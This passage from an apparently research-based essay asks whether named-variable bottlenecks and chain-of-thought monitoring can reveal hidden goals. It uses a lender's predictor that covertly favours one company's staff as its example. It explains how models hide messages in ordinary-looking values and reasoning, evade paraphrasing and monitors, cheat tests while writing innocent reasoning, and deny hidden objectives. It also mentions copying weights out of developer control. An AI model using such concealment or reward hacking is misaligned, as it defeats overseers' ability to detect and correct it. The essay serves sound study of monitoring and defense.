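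Some of those models needed the side channel because their second stage was too simple. For instance, a weighted sum of two concepts can't represent "exactly one of these is true", so the side channel has to supply that combination. A simple second stage can therefore increase reliance on a side channel, just as it can increase leakage.

An extra route doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. Skirzyński and colleagues omitted foot shape from the list of concepts in their task with fictional robots and tested three designs that could have passed it on by another route. None made up for the missing concept. The concept embedding model had stored the foot shape of unfamiliar robots, but made little use of it. A classifier trained to recover the foot shape from the model could do so 99% of the time.

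Debot and Marra propose a way to measure and reduce this reliance on the side channel. They replace the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the case and count how many predictions stay the same. Training can then penalise the difference. On a task of judging whether celebrities in photographs look young, the penalty made a simple model rely mostly on named concepts such as grey hair. Its accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty. Accuracy fell so little partly because the model had been using the side channel much more than the task required.

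A good score wouldn't rule out the lender's hidden goal. The side channel might change decisions only for applicants who work for the favoured company and fall just below the cut-off. If they make up one in 100 applicants, removing the side channel would leave 99% of decisions the same.

Havasi and colleagues built a model that offers a stricter option. They added 100 unnamed yes/no variables to the bird model and a small network that estimates those variables from the named concepts alone. Replacing the variables' real values with these estimates switches the side channel off. The model matched the accuracy of a leaky soft model with the same incomplete list of concepts when the side channel was on, but did no better than a hard model built without one when it was off. A lender could keep the side channel off for every applicant and restore the second premise, but the model would then be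 only as accurate as the named variables allow.

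## Whether a capable predictor can carry a goal in ordinary-looking values

With the side channel off, a hidden goal can reach the second stage only through the named values. The leakage in image classifiers arose by accident, but a predictor under pressure to conceal something could send more information through these values by choosing which ones to get wrong.

*Steganography* means carrying a hidden message in content that looks ordinary. In the textbook case, two prisoners exchange letters through a warden. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also alters them to spoil any hidden message. In the lender's predictor, the first stage corresponds to the prisoner who writes the letters, the second stage to the prisoner who reads them, and the inspector to the warden.

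### How much ordinary errors can hide

Suppose the lender accepts that each variable will be wrong for 5% of applicants. (Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3% of their attributes wrong.) A first stage that knows the true answers can choose where those errors fall. Among 1,000 values, there are about $2^{282}$ ways to place 50 errors, so their placement could distinguish that many messages, or 0.28 bits per value. As the list gets longer, this figure approaches

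$$h(D) = D\log_2\frac{1}{D} + (1-D)\log_2\frac{1}{1-D}$$

where $D$ is the error rate. This is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $D$, and $h(0.05)$ is about 0.29 bits.

Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give $h(D)$ as the hiding capacity of a variable that is "yes" half the time, for error rates up to one half. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) credits the classical result for such variables to Moulin and O'Sullivan. The reader of the message doesn't need to know the true values. The altered values can also have the same probability distribution as honest ones, in which case no statistical test on the values alone can reliably detect the message, and the inspector would have to check the values against the applications.

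When 5% of its answers are wrong, each of the eight loan variables carries only 0.71 bits about the fact it names, which leaves 0.29 bits for something else. Together, the variables can hide up to 2.3 bits per applicant. Honest answers alone would fill the bottleneck, so the hidden bits displace honest ones.

| Errors the lender tolerates | Hidden bits per variable | Hidden bits in eight variables |
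|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.8 |

Marking all the favoured company's staff takes 0.29 bits per applicant. The bound would rule that out only if the lender kept the error rate below about 0.4%. A preference that acts only near the cut-off needs 0.08 bits, so ruling it out would require an error rate below 0.1%.

These are upper limits, and they rest on several assumptions:

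- **The variables are independent and evenly balanced.** The loan example assumes this too, but real applicants don't fit it.
- **The list is long.** If at most one of an applicant's eight answers may be false, a true list can turn into only nine lists, counting itself. Those can distinguish $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, whereas the formula gives 4.3 for the same error rate. A predictor that treats each applicant separately can't pool its errors across applicants to make up the difference.
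- **The first stage knows the truth.** If its errors are real mistakes, it can't choose where they fall.
- **The second stage has learned the code.** Wang and Moulin assume that the writer and the reader agreed on one beforehand.

The lender could act as an active warden by flipping some values at random. Under Wang and Moulin's formula, flipping 10% of values cuts the capacity of the whole list by nearly half and the hidden capacity by about three quarters, from 2.3 bits to 0.55. That is still nearly twice the capacity needed to mark the company's staff.

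### False answers that need no code

The bound applies to messages that the second stage has to decode, but a preference can affect the forecast without being decoded. The first stage could change one unfavourable answer to "yes" for each of the company's staff. About 0.6% of all values would then be false, and even an honest second stage would raise the forecast, because it would treat those answers as true.

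Training the two stages separately, so that they can't develop a shared code, doesn't prevent this. Changing every unfavourable answer would make it easier to detect, though. An average employee has four unfavourable answers, and changing all four would make only 2.5% of values false. But about 5.4% of applicants would then have a perfect list, compared with 0.4% if no answers were changed, and the lender could notice that without opening any applications.

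### Whether a tighter channel encourages hiding

Halving the list would halve the hidden capacity, so a narrower bottleneck could be safer. That also depends on how it affects the incentives, and Sheffield and colleagues give arguments on both sides.

They worry that a model that produces a lot of text in one step, such as 10,000 tokens in parallel, might learn to write in ways that people can't follow, even if every token is an ordinary word. They therefore consider a rule limiting each pass through the network to a token or a sentence of output. But they also point out that allowing very little output increases the incentive to pack hidden information into each token.

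The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how much a channel can hide and the other about how much training rewards hiding. The branch manager's altered records show both effects on a small scale, since training favoured mixing the employer into the payment record only when the list had one or two variables. A list with a spare place can hold more, but training then rewards combining facts less.

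Spare room helps less if training also penalises the predictor for showing what it uses. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how training usually rewards language models for correct answers but may penalise reasoning steps that make the text too long or that users don't expect. A model that hides such a step can still use it to answer correctly, and it avoids the penalty. More room would relieve the pressure to keep the text short, but not the pressure to leave out steps users don't expect. If the lender's training penalised any visible reference to an employer, a longer list would just give the predictor more places to hide one.

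*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* (2022), an early proposal for designing around this problem, describes an agent that must turn its internal state into written notes and back as it plans. According to the proposal, this setup would create a strong incentive to hide extra information in the notes, since anything the agent doesn't write down is lost.

Its remedy uses two networks with different starting points and somewhat different training data. Both learn human language, so they should use words in broadly the same way. Neither is taught how to hide information, so their private codes should differ. Training then penalises each network for writing anything that the other network, or an earlier version of itself, would have been unlikely to write. According to the proposal, simply connecting the two networks and training them together would fail because they would eventually develop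 a shared code.

The proposal includes a possible test on networks that compress pictures of faces, with each variable assigned a meaning such as the angle of the face, but no results. It also describes two possible weaknesses. Hiding might return quickly once the penalty stopped, because the machinery for it would still be in the network, and some ways of hiding information may be natural enough for both networks to find.

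In the lender's case, if two predictors learned from the same altered records, both could learn to report a clean payment history for the company's staff. Their answers would agree, so the penalty wouldn't correct the false ones. Comparing networks removes quirks found in only one of them, but not what both learned from their shared data.

### What models can hide so far

Wang and Moulin proved that undetectable messages are possible, but not that a trained network would find a way to send them. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) report in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* that the models they tested had only rudimentary abilities, both in how much they could hide and in how well they hid it. The models did markedly better when told explicitly how to do it.

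Experiments in 2026 distinguished a model's ability to hide a message it already has from its ability to reason in hidden form. A model reasons in hidden form when it stores intermediate results in innocent-looking text and reads them back to continue the calculation.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could hide given number sequences in answers to everyday questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without error, and a monitor based on another Claude model didn't detect them. Longer sequences were much harder, and no model exactly reproduced a sequence of 16 or more digits. Ability rose within some model families, with average accuracy increasing from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

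Karpov tested hidden reasoning by giving five models problems that they could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering at once. In any combination of model and problem type, hidden reasoning solved at most 11% of the problems, and in most combinations it solved none. Models did at least as well by writing a row of full stops before answering. With the full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem that it solved with hidden reasoning, plus 128 more.

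Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found the same gap when they trained models. With reinforcement learning, one open model learned to hide given messages almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. Its accuracy on hidden reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. The model got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. This suggests it worked out the first value internally and wrote it down, but never used the text as working memory. Training directly on worked examples taught some models to reason in hidden form, though it took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as teaching them to hide a message.

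Tasks whose visible answer contained many arbitrary choices were an exception. On these, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden yes/no state through 24 steps and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written working. A large open model learned to do something similar when training rewarded only its final answer. The researchers had described the hiding method to the model, but it learned on its own that using the method would help. Schulz and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is much harder than hidden messaging but is achievable when the visible text offers a convenient way to hide it.

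These results are fairly reassuring about chains of thought but much less so about named variables. Concealing a long calculation requires hidden reasoning, which is hard for language models. The lender's first stage reasons privately and only has to pass on a fact it already has, which requires hidden messaging, an ability that models learn quickly.

### How the second stage could learn the code

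A message is useful only if something can read it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested writing and reading separately and found that language models often failed to read hidden messages that a program could confirm were there. In some cases, the models kept returning the original message after the researchers had changed it. Tests that count only successful exchanges may therefore understate what models can write and count some guesses as decoding.

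A language model that reads another model's text has to work out the code from instructions or examples. The lender's two stages can learn theirs together, and the way they train makes this easier. Neural networks usually learn by passing small corrections backwards from the output to adjust each layer. In an ordinary language model, those corrections stop at each written token, because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a warning sign if developers let corrections flow back through the text, since the text's meaning could then drift towards whatever is useful to the next layer.

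Joint training of a concept bottleneck model passes corrections from the second stage back to the first. If a fact about the employer would help the second stage, these corrections push the first stage to adjust its values to supply it. Independent training blocks these corrections, while sequential training still lets the second stage learn to read patterns in the first stage's output. Independent training is therefore the best of the three if the lender wants to rule out a learned code, though it reduces accuracy somewhat and would still let plain false answers through.

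### What rewording removes

A warden can disrupt hidden messages in a text by having another model reword it, as researchers do when they test a chain of thought for hidden information. Rewording limits how much information the text can carry through its exact wording, apart from its meaning.

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives rewording. A program hid a random string of bits in the answer to a question, a model reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. They estimated capacity from how often the decoder got the whole string right. If it recovered a 30-bit string one time in ten and learned nothing the rest of the time, the capacity would be about 2.5 bits. They used the strongest hiding methods they could build, assuming that a language model acting alone would do no better. They chose a rewording model weaker than the one that wrote most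 of the answers, so that it would be unlikely to understand and preserve a hidden message.

Under the right conditions, no method got an average of more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text past the rewording model. Showing that model the original question and telling it to keep only what was relevant helped limit what got through.

Although three bits per kilobyte is very little for hidden reasoning, it is more than enough for a simple preference. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters could carry 9 bits, about 30 times the amount needed to indicate whether an applicant works for the favoured company. Some methods may also do better than those tested in 2023. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) reports hidden content that survives ordinary rewording more often, though a rewording model that specifically targets such content can remove much of it.

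Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for hidden reasoning. The researchers had another model reword 10,000 of Claude's correct solutions to mathematics problems, then trained the underlying base model on either the originals or the reworded copies. Accuracy was very close in both cases, which suggests that the exact wording contributed little.

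The retraining was included because an unfamiliar style can distract a model. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks reduced accuracy by 7%, even without any rewording.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with 9,000 mathematics transcripts for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. Performance was again very similar with original and reworded reasoning. An online summary of the card, *Section 4b*, reports about 86% for both, compared with 16% for a model trained on empty reasoning. The model needed its written reasoning, but nearly all of the benefit remained after rewording.

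This is good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't rely on a private code to solve mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about hidden goals. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model and involved no tools. Anthropic notes that a model can avoid encoded reasoning and still leave out things a monitor would want to know. The test is also designed to find hidden content that improves average performance. A preference for one company's staff wouldn't help solve mathematics problems, so removing it wouldn't lower the score.

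Sheffield and colleagues argue that a comparison of average performance might well miss a model that used hidden reasoning only once, to copy its weights out of its developer's control. They are more hopeful about catching sabotage that has to be spread over many tasks and needs careful thought each time. Developers could spot-check those tasks by running the model with and without rewording and looking for substantial differences.

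### The cost of rewording everything

A developer could go further and reword a model's reasoning continually while people use it. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to make the model much more expensive to run, partly because it could no longer reuse the intermediate results stored for the original text. Rewording can also reduce accuracy, because it sometimes removes hedges such as "perhaps" that a model may need to keep track of which steps are uncertain.

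Less frequent rewording saves money but gives up much of the protection. A model could reason in hidden form for several pages and then state its conclusion in plain words, and the rewording would keep the conclusion. Choosing a model to do the rewording is also difficult, because a weak one may miss something important, while a strong one, especially a copy of the model under suspicion, might cooperate with the suspected model.

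Some hidden content would survive even perfect paraphrasing, because it lies in the meaning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that uses "good" to mean "bad". Every paraphrase of "this is a good applicant" would preserve the hidden message. They think a model would be unlikely to stumble on a sophisticated system of this kind, in which a whole language has a second meaning besides its apparent one. That seems right for long passages of reasoning, where thousands of words would have to fit both meanings.

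A list of eight answers has far fewer words to keep consistent, so the predictor can easily use "no missed payments" to also mean that the applicant works for the favoured company. Rewording the answers doesn't remove this second meaning, because a "yes" has no style to change. The lender can only find it by checking the answers against the facts.

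## Whether an inspector can recognise a goal in the variables

An inspector may read the lender's list and see nothing wrong, even if every value on it is accurate. The fifth premise, that someone who reads the values can recognise a goal in them, depends on the inspector's knowledge and reasoning as well as on the list.

### What reading the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give this problem a mathematical form. They use four variables:

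- $X$ is the prompt, such as a loan application.
- $Z$ is the reasoning that the model writes after reading the prompt.
- $O$ is the output, which depends on the prompt and the reasoning.
- $Y$ is the attribute the inspector wants to detect, such as whether the output favours a certain company. It depends only on the prompt and the output.

In the lender's predictor, the eight values take the place of $Z$ and the forecast takes the place of $O$.

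Imagine two ideal inspectors who know exactly how the model behaves. One reads only the prompt, the other also reads the reasoning, and both guess $Y$. Anwar and colleagues prove that the second inspector's advantage in accuracy, $\delta$, satisfies

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

Here $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the information about the attribute that a reader gains from the reasoning after reading the prompt. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69.

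The proof compares the probabilities an inspector would give to each value of $Y$ before and after reading the reasoning. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the total change in those probabilities, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of twice the information gained.

If the reasoning contains 0.01 bits of information about the attribute, for example, reading it can raise an inspector's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. For a yes/no attribute whose two values are equally likely, the actual maximum is about 6 points.

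High accuracy requires much more information than moderate accuracy. Anwar and colleagues calculate that when an attribute has two equally likely values and the prompt gives no clue to which one holds, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% at least 0.53 bits and 99% at least 0.92 bits.

### When necessary reasoning leaves the attribute out

A model may need its written reasoning to produce an answer without that reasoning revealing what the inspector wants to know. Anwar and colleagues show this by splitting the information that the reasoning gives about the output:

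$$I(Z;O \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(Z;O \mid X,Y)$$

The first term on the right is about the attribute, and the second is about everything else in the output. If a task requires written reasoning, the left-hand side must be positive, but the second term could account for all of it.

Suppose a language model draws up loan offers. For a given applicant, it chooses between two repayment schedules with equal probability, and it has to write out the instalments to get them right. It also recommends one of two insurers with equal probability, but makes that choice in the final pass without writing about it. One of the insurers belongs to the favoured company.

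The reasoning reveals the schedule, which is 1 bit about the offer, but nothing about the insurer, so the split is $1 = 0 + 1$. An inspector who reads every line will still guess the insurer correctly only half the time. If the model had also discussed the insurers in its reasoning, the split would be $2 = 1 + 1$, and the inspector would always identify the insurer correctly.

This is the limit of the necessity argument that Emmons and colleagues tested, which covers only the hard part of a task.

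### Two errors of a real inspector

A real inspector is less accurate than an ideal one, but Anwar and colleagues prove that the loss in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the real inspector's probabilities for $Y$ are from the ideal inspector's. $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of two other errors.

The *information gap* is the inspector's error in predicting the output from the reasoning. For example, suppose the guarantor variable secretly marks the company's staff and raises forecasts by 8 percentage points. An inspector who expects a guarantor to add 2 points has an information gap.

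The *elicitation error* is the error an inspector makes in judging the attribute when they already know the output. An inspector may know that an applicant's forecast will be 78% without realising that this favours the company. To realise it, the inspector would have to notice the employer in the application, know that an honest forecast would be 70%, and connect the two.

The lender can eliminate the information gap by running the second stage on all 256 possible lists and recording the forecasts in a table. An inspector could then see that a guarantor is worth 8 points. This advantage of a small bottleneck disappears quickly as the list grows. For the 112 yes/no attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird models, the table would need about $5 \times 10^{33}$ rows. The table also can't show who gets a "yes" under "guarantor", because the first stage determines that.

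Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current language models, because these models have little ability to reason in hidden form. They cite cases where misleading justifications distracted monitors, or where text planted in the reasoning took control of the monitors. They suggest using more capable monitors, giving them more time to compute, and asking for the judgement in better ways.

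*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* gives further evidence that reading isn't enough. Language models already do very well on existing monitoring benchmarks, so the paper introduces five harder tasks, including spotting flattery and flagging answers that are unusual for the model. Methods trained on data for one task could do well on that task, but ordinary language-model monitors struggled to generalise. An inspector looking for an unknown goal has no such training data.

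### A model as its own reader

An inspector who predicts the output by running the model itself has no information gap. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment by Stickland and Korbak, a model trained to write hidden reasoning was its own best monitor, since any other monitor would have had to learn the model's code first.

An inspector can run a model without trusting its account of itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether models would admit to hidden objectives when questioned. The ordinary model consistently denied having one, even when it did. After training to report its own behaviour, its answers scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. Because the objectives in these tests came from the model's instructions, the results are weaker evidence that a model could report a preference that training had left in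 its weights. The lender's predictor can't be questioned this way, since it only returns a number.

### Information that an inspector can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a variable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because such a reader could decode them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

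Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $V$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use:

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$$

$H_V(Y \mid Z)$ is the smallest average loss that any rule in the family $V$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $Z$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the smallest average loss without using $Z$. If $V$ contains every possible rule, the difference $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$ is ordinary mutual information.

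The recoded list described earlier shows the difference. In it, "low existing debt" was "yes" when the true answers about income and debt agreed, so an inspector who compares it with "steady income" learns 1 bit about debt. An inspector who looks at one variable at a time learns nothing about debt from either one. The mutual information is 1 bit for both inspectors, but the usable information is 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second.

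Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decoding a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes the contents usable. Usable information also depends on direction, because some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. A first stage could easily turn an employer's name into an odd pattern of answers that an inspector couldn't turn back into a name. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, whose internal representations can contain a lot of information about a label but little that a given predictor can use.

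The lender's first stage always produces the same list for the same application, so an ideal inspector who had the application and knew the predictor could work out the list without seeing it. By Anwar and colleagues' definition, reading the list would add nothing for that inspector. It helps real inspectors because it saves them some of the work.

The same reasoning applies to a chain of thought. Since $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal inspector who reads both can't do worse than one who reads the reasoning instead. But Anwar and colleagues show that a real inspector may do better with the reasoning if it states what the output only implies. For example, an inspector may struggle to tell from a program's code that it cheats, but easily recognise a plan to cheat in the reasoning.

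### Training a model to reveal more

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether training can keep reasoning informative. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on tasks where it could cheat. Another model monitored it, with access to the prompt and the reasoning but not the output.

In the coding task, the prompt included two of the three tests that a correct program should pass. The task reward depended only on those two, so the model could earn it by writing code that worked only for them. The researchers had first trained the model on a few examples of such code so that it would explore this option. In the mathematics task, the automatic checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number, and the prompt included a hint that negative answers would earn more.

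Some runs used the task reward alone. Others added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest, which put the model under pressure to fool the monitor. A third set added a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the output.

To calculate the third reward, the researchers had the model write 16 chains of thought and outputs for each prompt. For output $o_i$ and its own chain $z_i$, the estimate is

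$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 5% after each of the other 15. The average is about 9.7%, and the estimate is about 3 bits. If the output is equally likely after all 16 chains, the estimate is zero, because it doesn't matter which chain the model wrote.

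The table gives averages near the end of training. "Cheated" means that the output earned the task reward but failed the true test.

| Task and reward | Monitor correct | Model cheated | Model truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Coding, plus fooling the monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Coding, plus mutual information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, task only | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
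| Mathematics, plus fooling the monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics, plus mutual information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |

Trained on the task reward alone, the coding model cheated almost every time, and its reasoning usually revealed the cheating. Under pressure from the monitor, it cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went back to cheating.

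The mathematics model's reasoning hid its cheating even though nothing rewarded it for fooling the monitor. It wrote what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative answer. The same thing happened in a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where the model could cheat by writing an empty statement that passed the syntax check. The monitor was right only 16% of the time there under the task reward alone. The mathematics model need not have planned to conceal its cheating, because putting a minus sign in front of a number takes no reasoning that it would have to write out.

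The mutual-information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks, but the evidence that it made the remaining cheating visible is weaker. In the mathematics runs with this reward, the model cheated 1.3% of the time, so a monitor that never flagged cheating would have been right 98.7% of the time, more often than the real monitor. In the Lean runs with this reward, the model cheated 25.8% of the time. The real monitor was right 51.2% of the time, while one that never flagged cheating would have been right 74.2% of the time.

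Coverage, a separate measure, gives better evidence of openness. Another language model graded how completely the reasoning explained the route to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the coding task, the average score was 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 with pressure from the monitor and 2.6 with the mutual-information reward.

Text can be very easy to follow and still fail to reveal a simple form of cheating. The same model also graded how easily a person could follow the text, and every kind of run scored at least 3.9 out of 4, including the mathematics runs where the monitor was right 6.4% of the time.

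Models trained with the extra mutual-information reward scored several percentage points lower than models trained directly on the true test, which succeeded 78.3% of the time on coding and 23.6% on mathematics. In some settings, weighting the extra reward too heavily made models write very simple reasoning or broken outputs.

### Raising information or capping it

Anwar and colleagues increase the information that a language model's reasoning gives about its output. A model can ignore what it has written, so rewarding this link makes the text matter more. The lender addresses a different weakness by capping the information that its list carries about the application. The list already determines the forecast, but the lender needs it to contain less irrelevant information and to mean what it appears to mean.

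Neither approach guarantees that the variables will have a plain meaning. Anwar and colleagues compute their estimate from the model's own probabilities, so a private code that the model can decode scores as high as ordinary English. They tested for this problem by rewarding a smaller model for both solving simple equations and leading the monitor to predict a wrong answer.

Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly every chain, but the model still solved almost 60% of the equations. In one of the five runs with the reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three others, it showed more of its working but sometimes included mistakes that it didn't carry into its answer. In the remaining run, where the researchers had told the monitor to overlook missing steps, the model wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow,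 got by far the highest information estimate and failed at the equations.

Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the estimate from another model's probabilities, since a code that model couldn't decode would do little to improve its predictions. This would reward usable information instead of mutual information, though they expect it to be harder to estimate and train. For a list of named variables, the closest equivalent would be to reward the predictor when an independent reader, given only the names and values, can predict the forecast. That would discourage a guarantor variable with a surprising 8-point effect, but not a false "yes" whose effect on the forecast is what the reader expects.

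### Testing how much a monitor can detect

Researchers need tests with known answers to find out what monitors miss. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 such evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find the cause of the changed behaviour in the reasoning.
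- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines its main score as the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and passes 90% of clean ones scores 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, however rare the problem is, so this score avoids the weakness of plain accuracy in Anwar and colleagues' results.

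OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the model's actions and answers, which is consistent with the theory of usable information. Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability scores. OpenAI published these results nine months before it reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra.

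The tests also suggested that a smaller model reasoning at length is easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model reasoning briefly, but needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a *monitorability tax*. The lender also gives something up for a readable list, but mainly accuracy.

Monitors also improved when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had affected its answer. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. OpenAI takes the smaller benefit from the replies alone as a sign that models are not forthcoming with users.

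Results varied by behaviour, and scores were very low on one test of flattery. OpenAI warns that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that many kinds of behaviour remain untested. Other researchers have since used the public versions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), for example, applied six of them to 12 models, with monitors that couldn't see the final answers.

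### Why one case rarely reveals a goal

A tester who adds a hint to a prompt usually can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) calls an outcome *intervention-caused* if it occurs with the hint but would not have occurred without it. Testers can't observe the same response under both conditions, so they compare rates across many responses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it for each prompt. Its developers used separate responses to select the prompts where the intervention had an effect, because reusing the same responses would have favoured effects exaggerated by chance.

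The lender's inspector has the same difficulty. Half of all applicants have a steady income, so half of the favoured company's staff, or 2.5% of all applicants, don't. If the first stage gives four in five of these staff a false "yes", the share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 52%.

An inspector learns almost nothing from one answer about whether a predictor is dishonest. A "yes" is only 1.04 times as likely from the dishonest predictor as from an honest one, so an inspector who put the probability of dishonesty at 10% should raise it to 10.4% after a "yes". On average, each answer gives about 0.001 bits of evidence.

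The evidence accumulates slowly. For a fifty-fifty variable, the standard error of the share in $n$ cases is $0.5/\sqrt n$. A two-point shift equals two standard errors when

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{\sqrt n} = 0.02, \qquad n = 2{,}500$$

Even then, this test would miss the shift about half the time by chance. An auditor would need about 10,000 cases to catch it 98% of the time. The auditor would also have to know that the true share was 50%, since a change in who applies for loans could produce the same shift.

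Checking the answers against the applications is much more efficient. If the first stage made no other mistakes, checking 150 applications would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false "yes". If it also made ordinary mistakes, the auditor would have to sort the mistakes by employer, address, age and anything else that might matter to work out whom they favoured.

Searching many possibilities creates false alarms. If the auditor compared forecasts with repayments for 1,000 employers, about 23 would appear favoured by more than two standard errors by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm to 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors. Detecting an inflated forecast of 78% would then take about 500 borrowers instead of 130, or 10,000 applications if one applicant in 20 works for the company.

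A better test than reading or counting is for the lender to change the employer on an application, run the predictor again and see whether the forecast changes. The predictor always gives the same forecast for the same input, so any difference must come from the change. If the lender swapped employers within a hundred randomly chosen pairs of applicants, about ten pairs would include exactly one member of the company's staff, so the lender would probably have several chances to see the preference. The test works best when the lender can also change the bank statements and other documents that reveal the employer. The lender would still have to decide whether the employer is a legitimate reason for a different forecast.

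### Experiments with planted goals

The most direct test of the whole argument would be to plant a known goal in a predictor with named variables and vary how many bits the variables could carry. At each capacity, researchers could measure whether the goal still affected the forecasts and whether inspectors who didn't know about it could find it.

No published experiment appears to have planted a goal in a model, varied the bottleneck's capacity, and tested whether an inspector could recognise the goal in the variables. Among studies of capacity, Almudévar and colleagues come closest. They varied a penalty on the extra information in each named variable, but planted no goal. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in the training data of concept bottleneck models. The triggers changed the models' answers, and human assessors found the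 altered concepts hard to spot. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied a language model without a structured bottleneck. They trained it to decide loans by a hidden rule while justifying each decision from the applicant's finances. A strong monitor flagged it hardly more often than a model without the rule.
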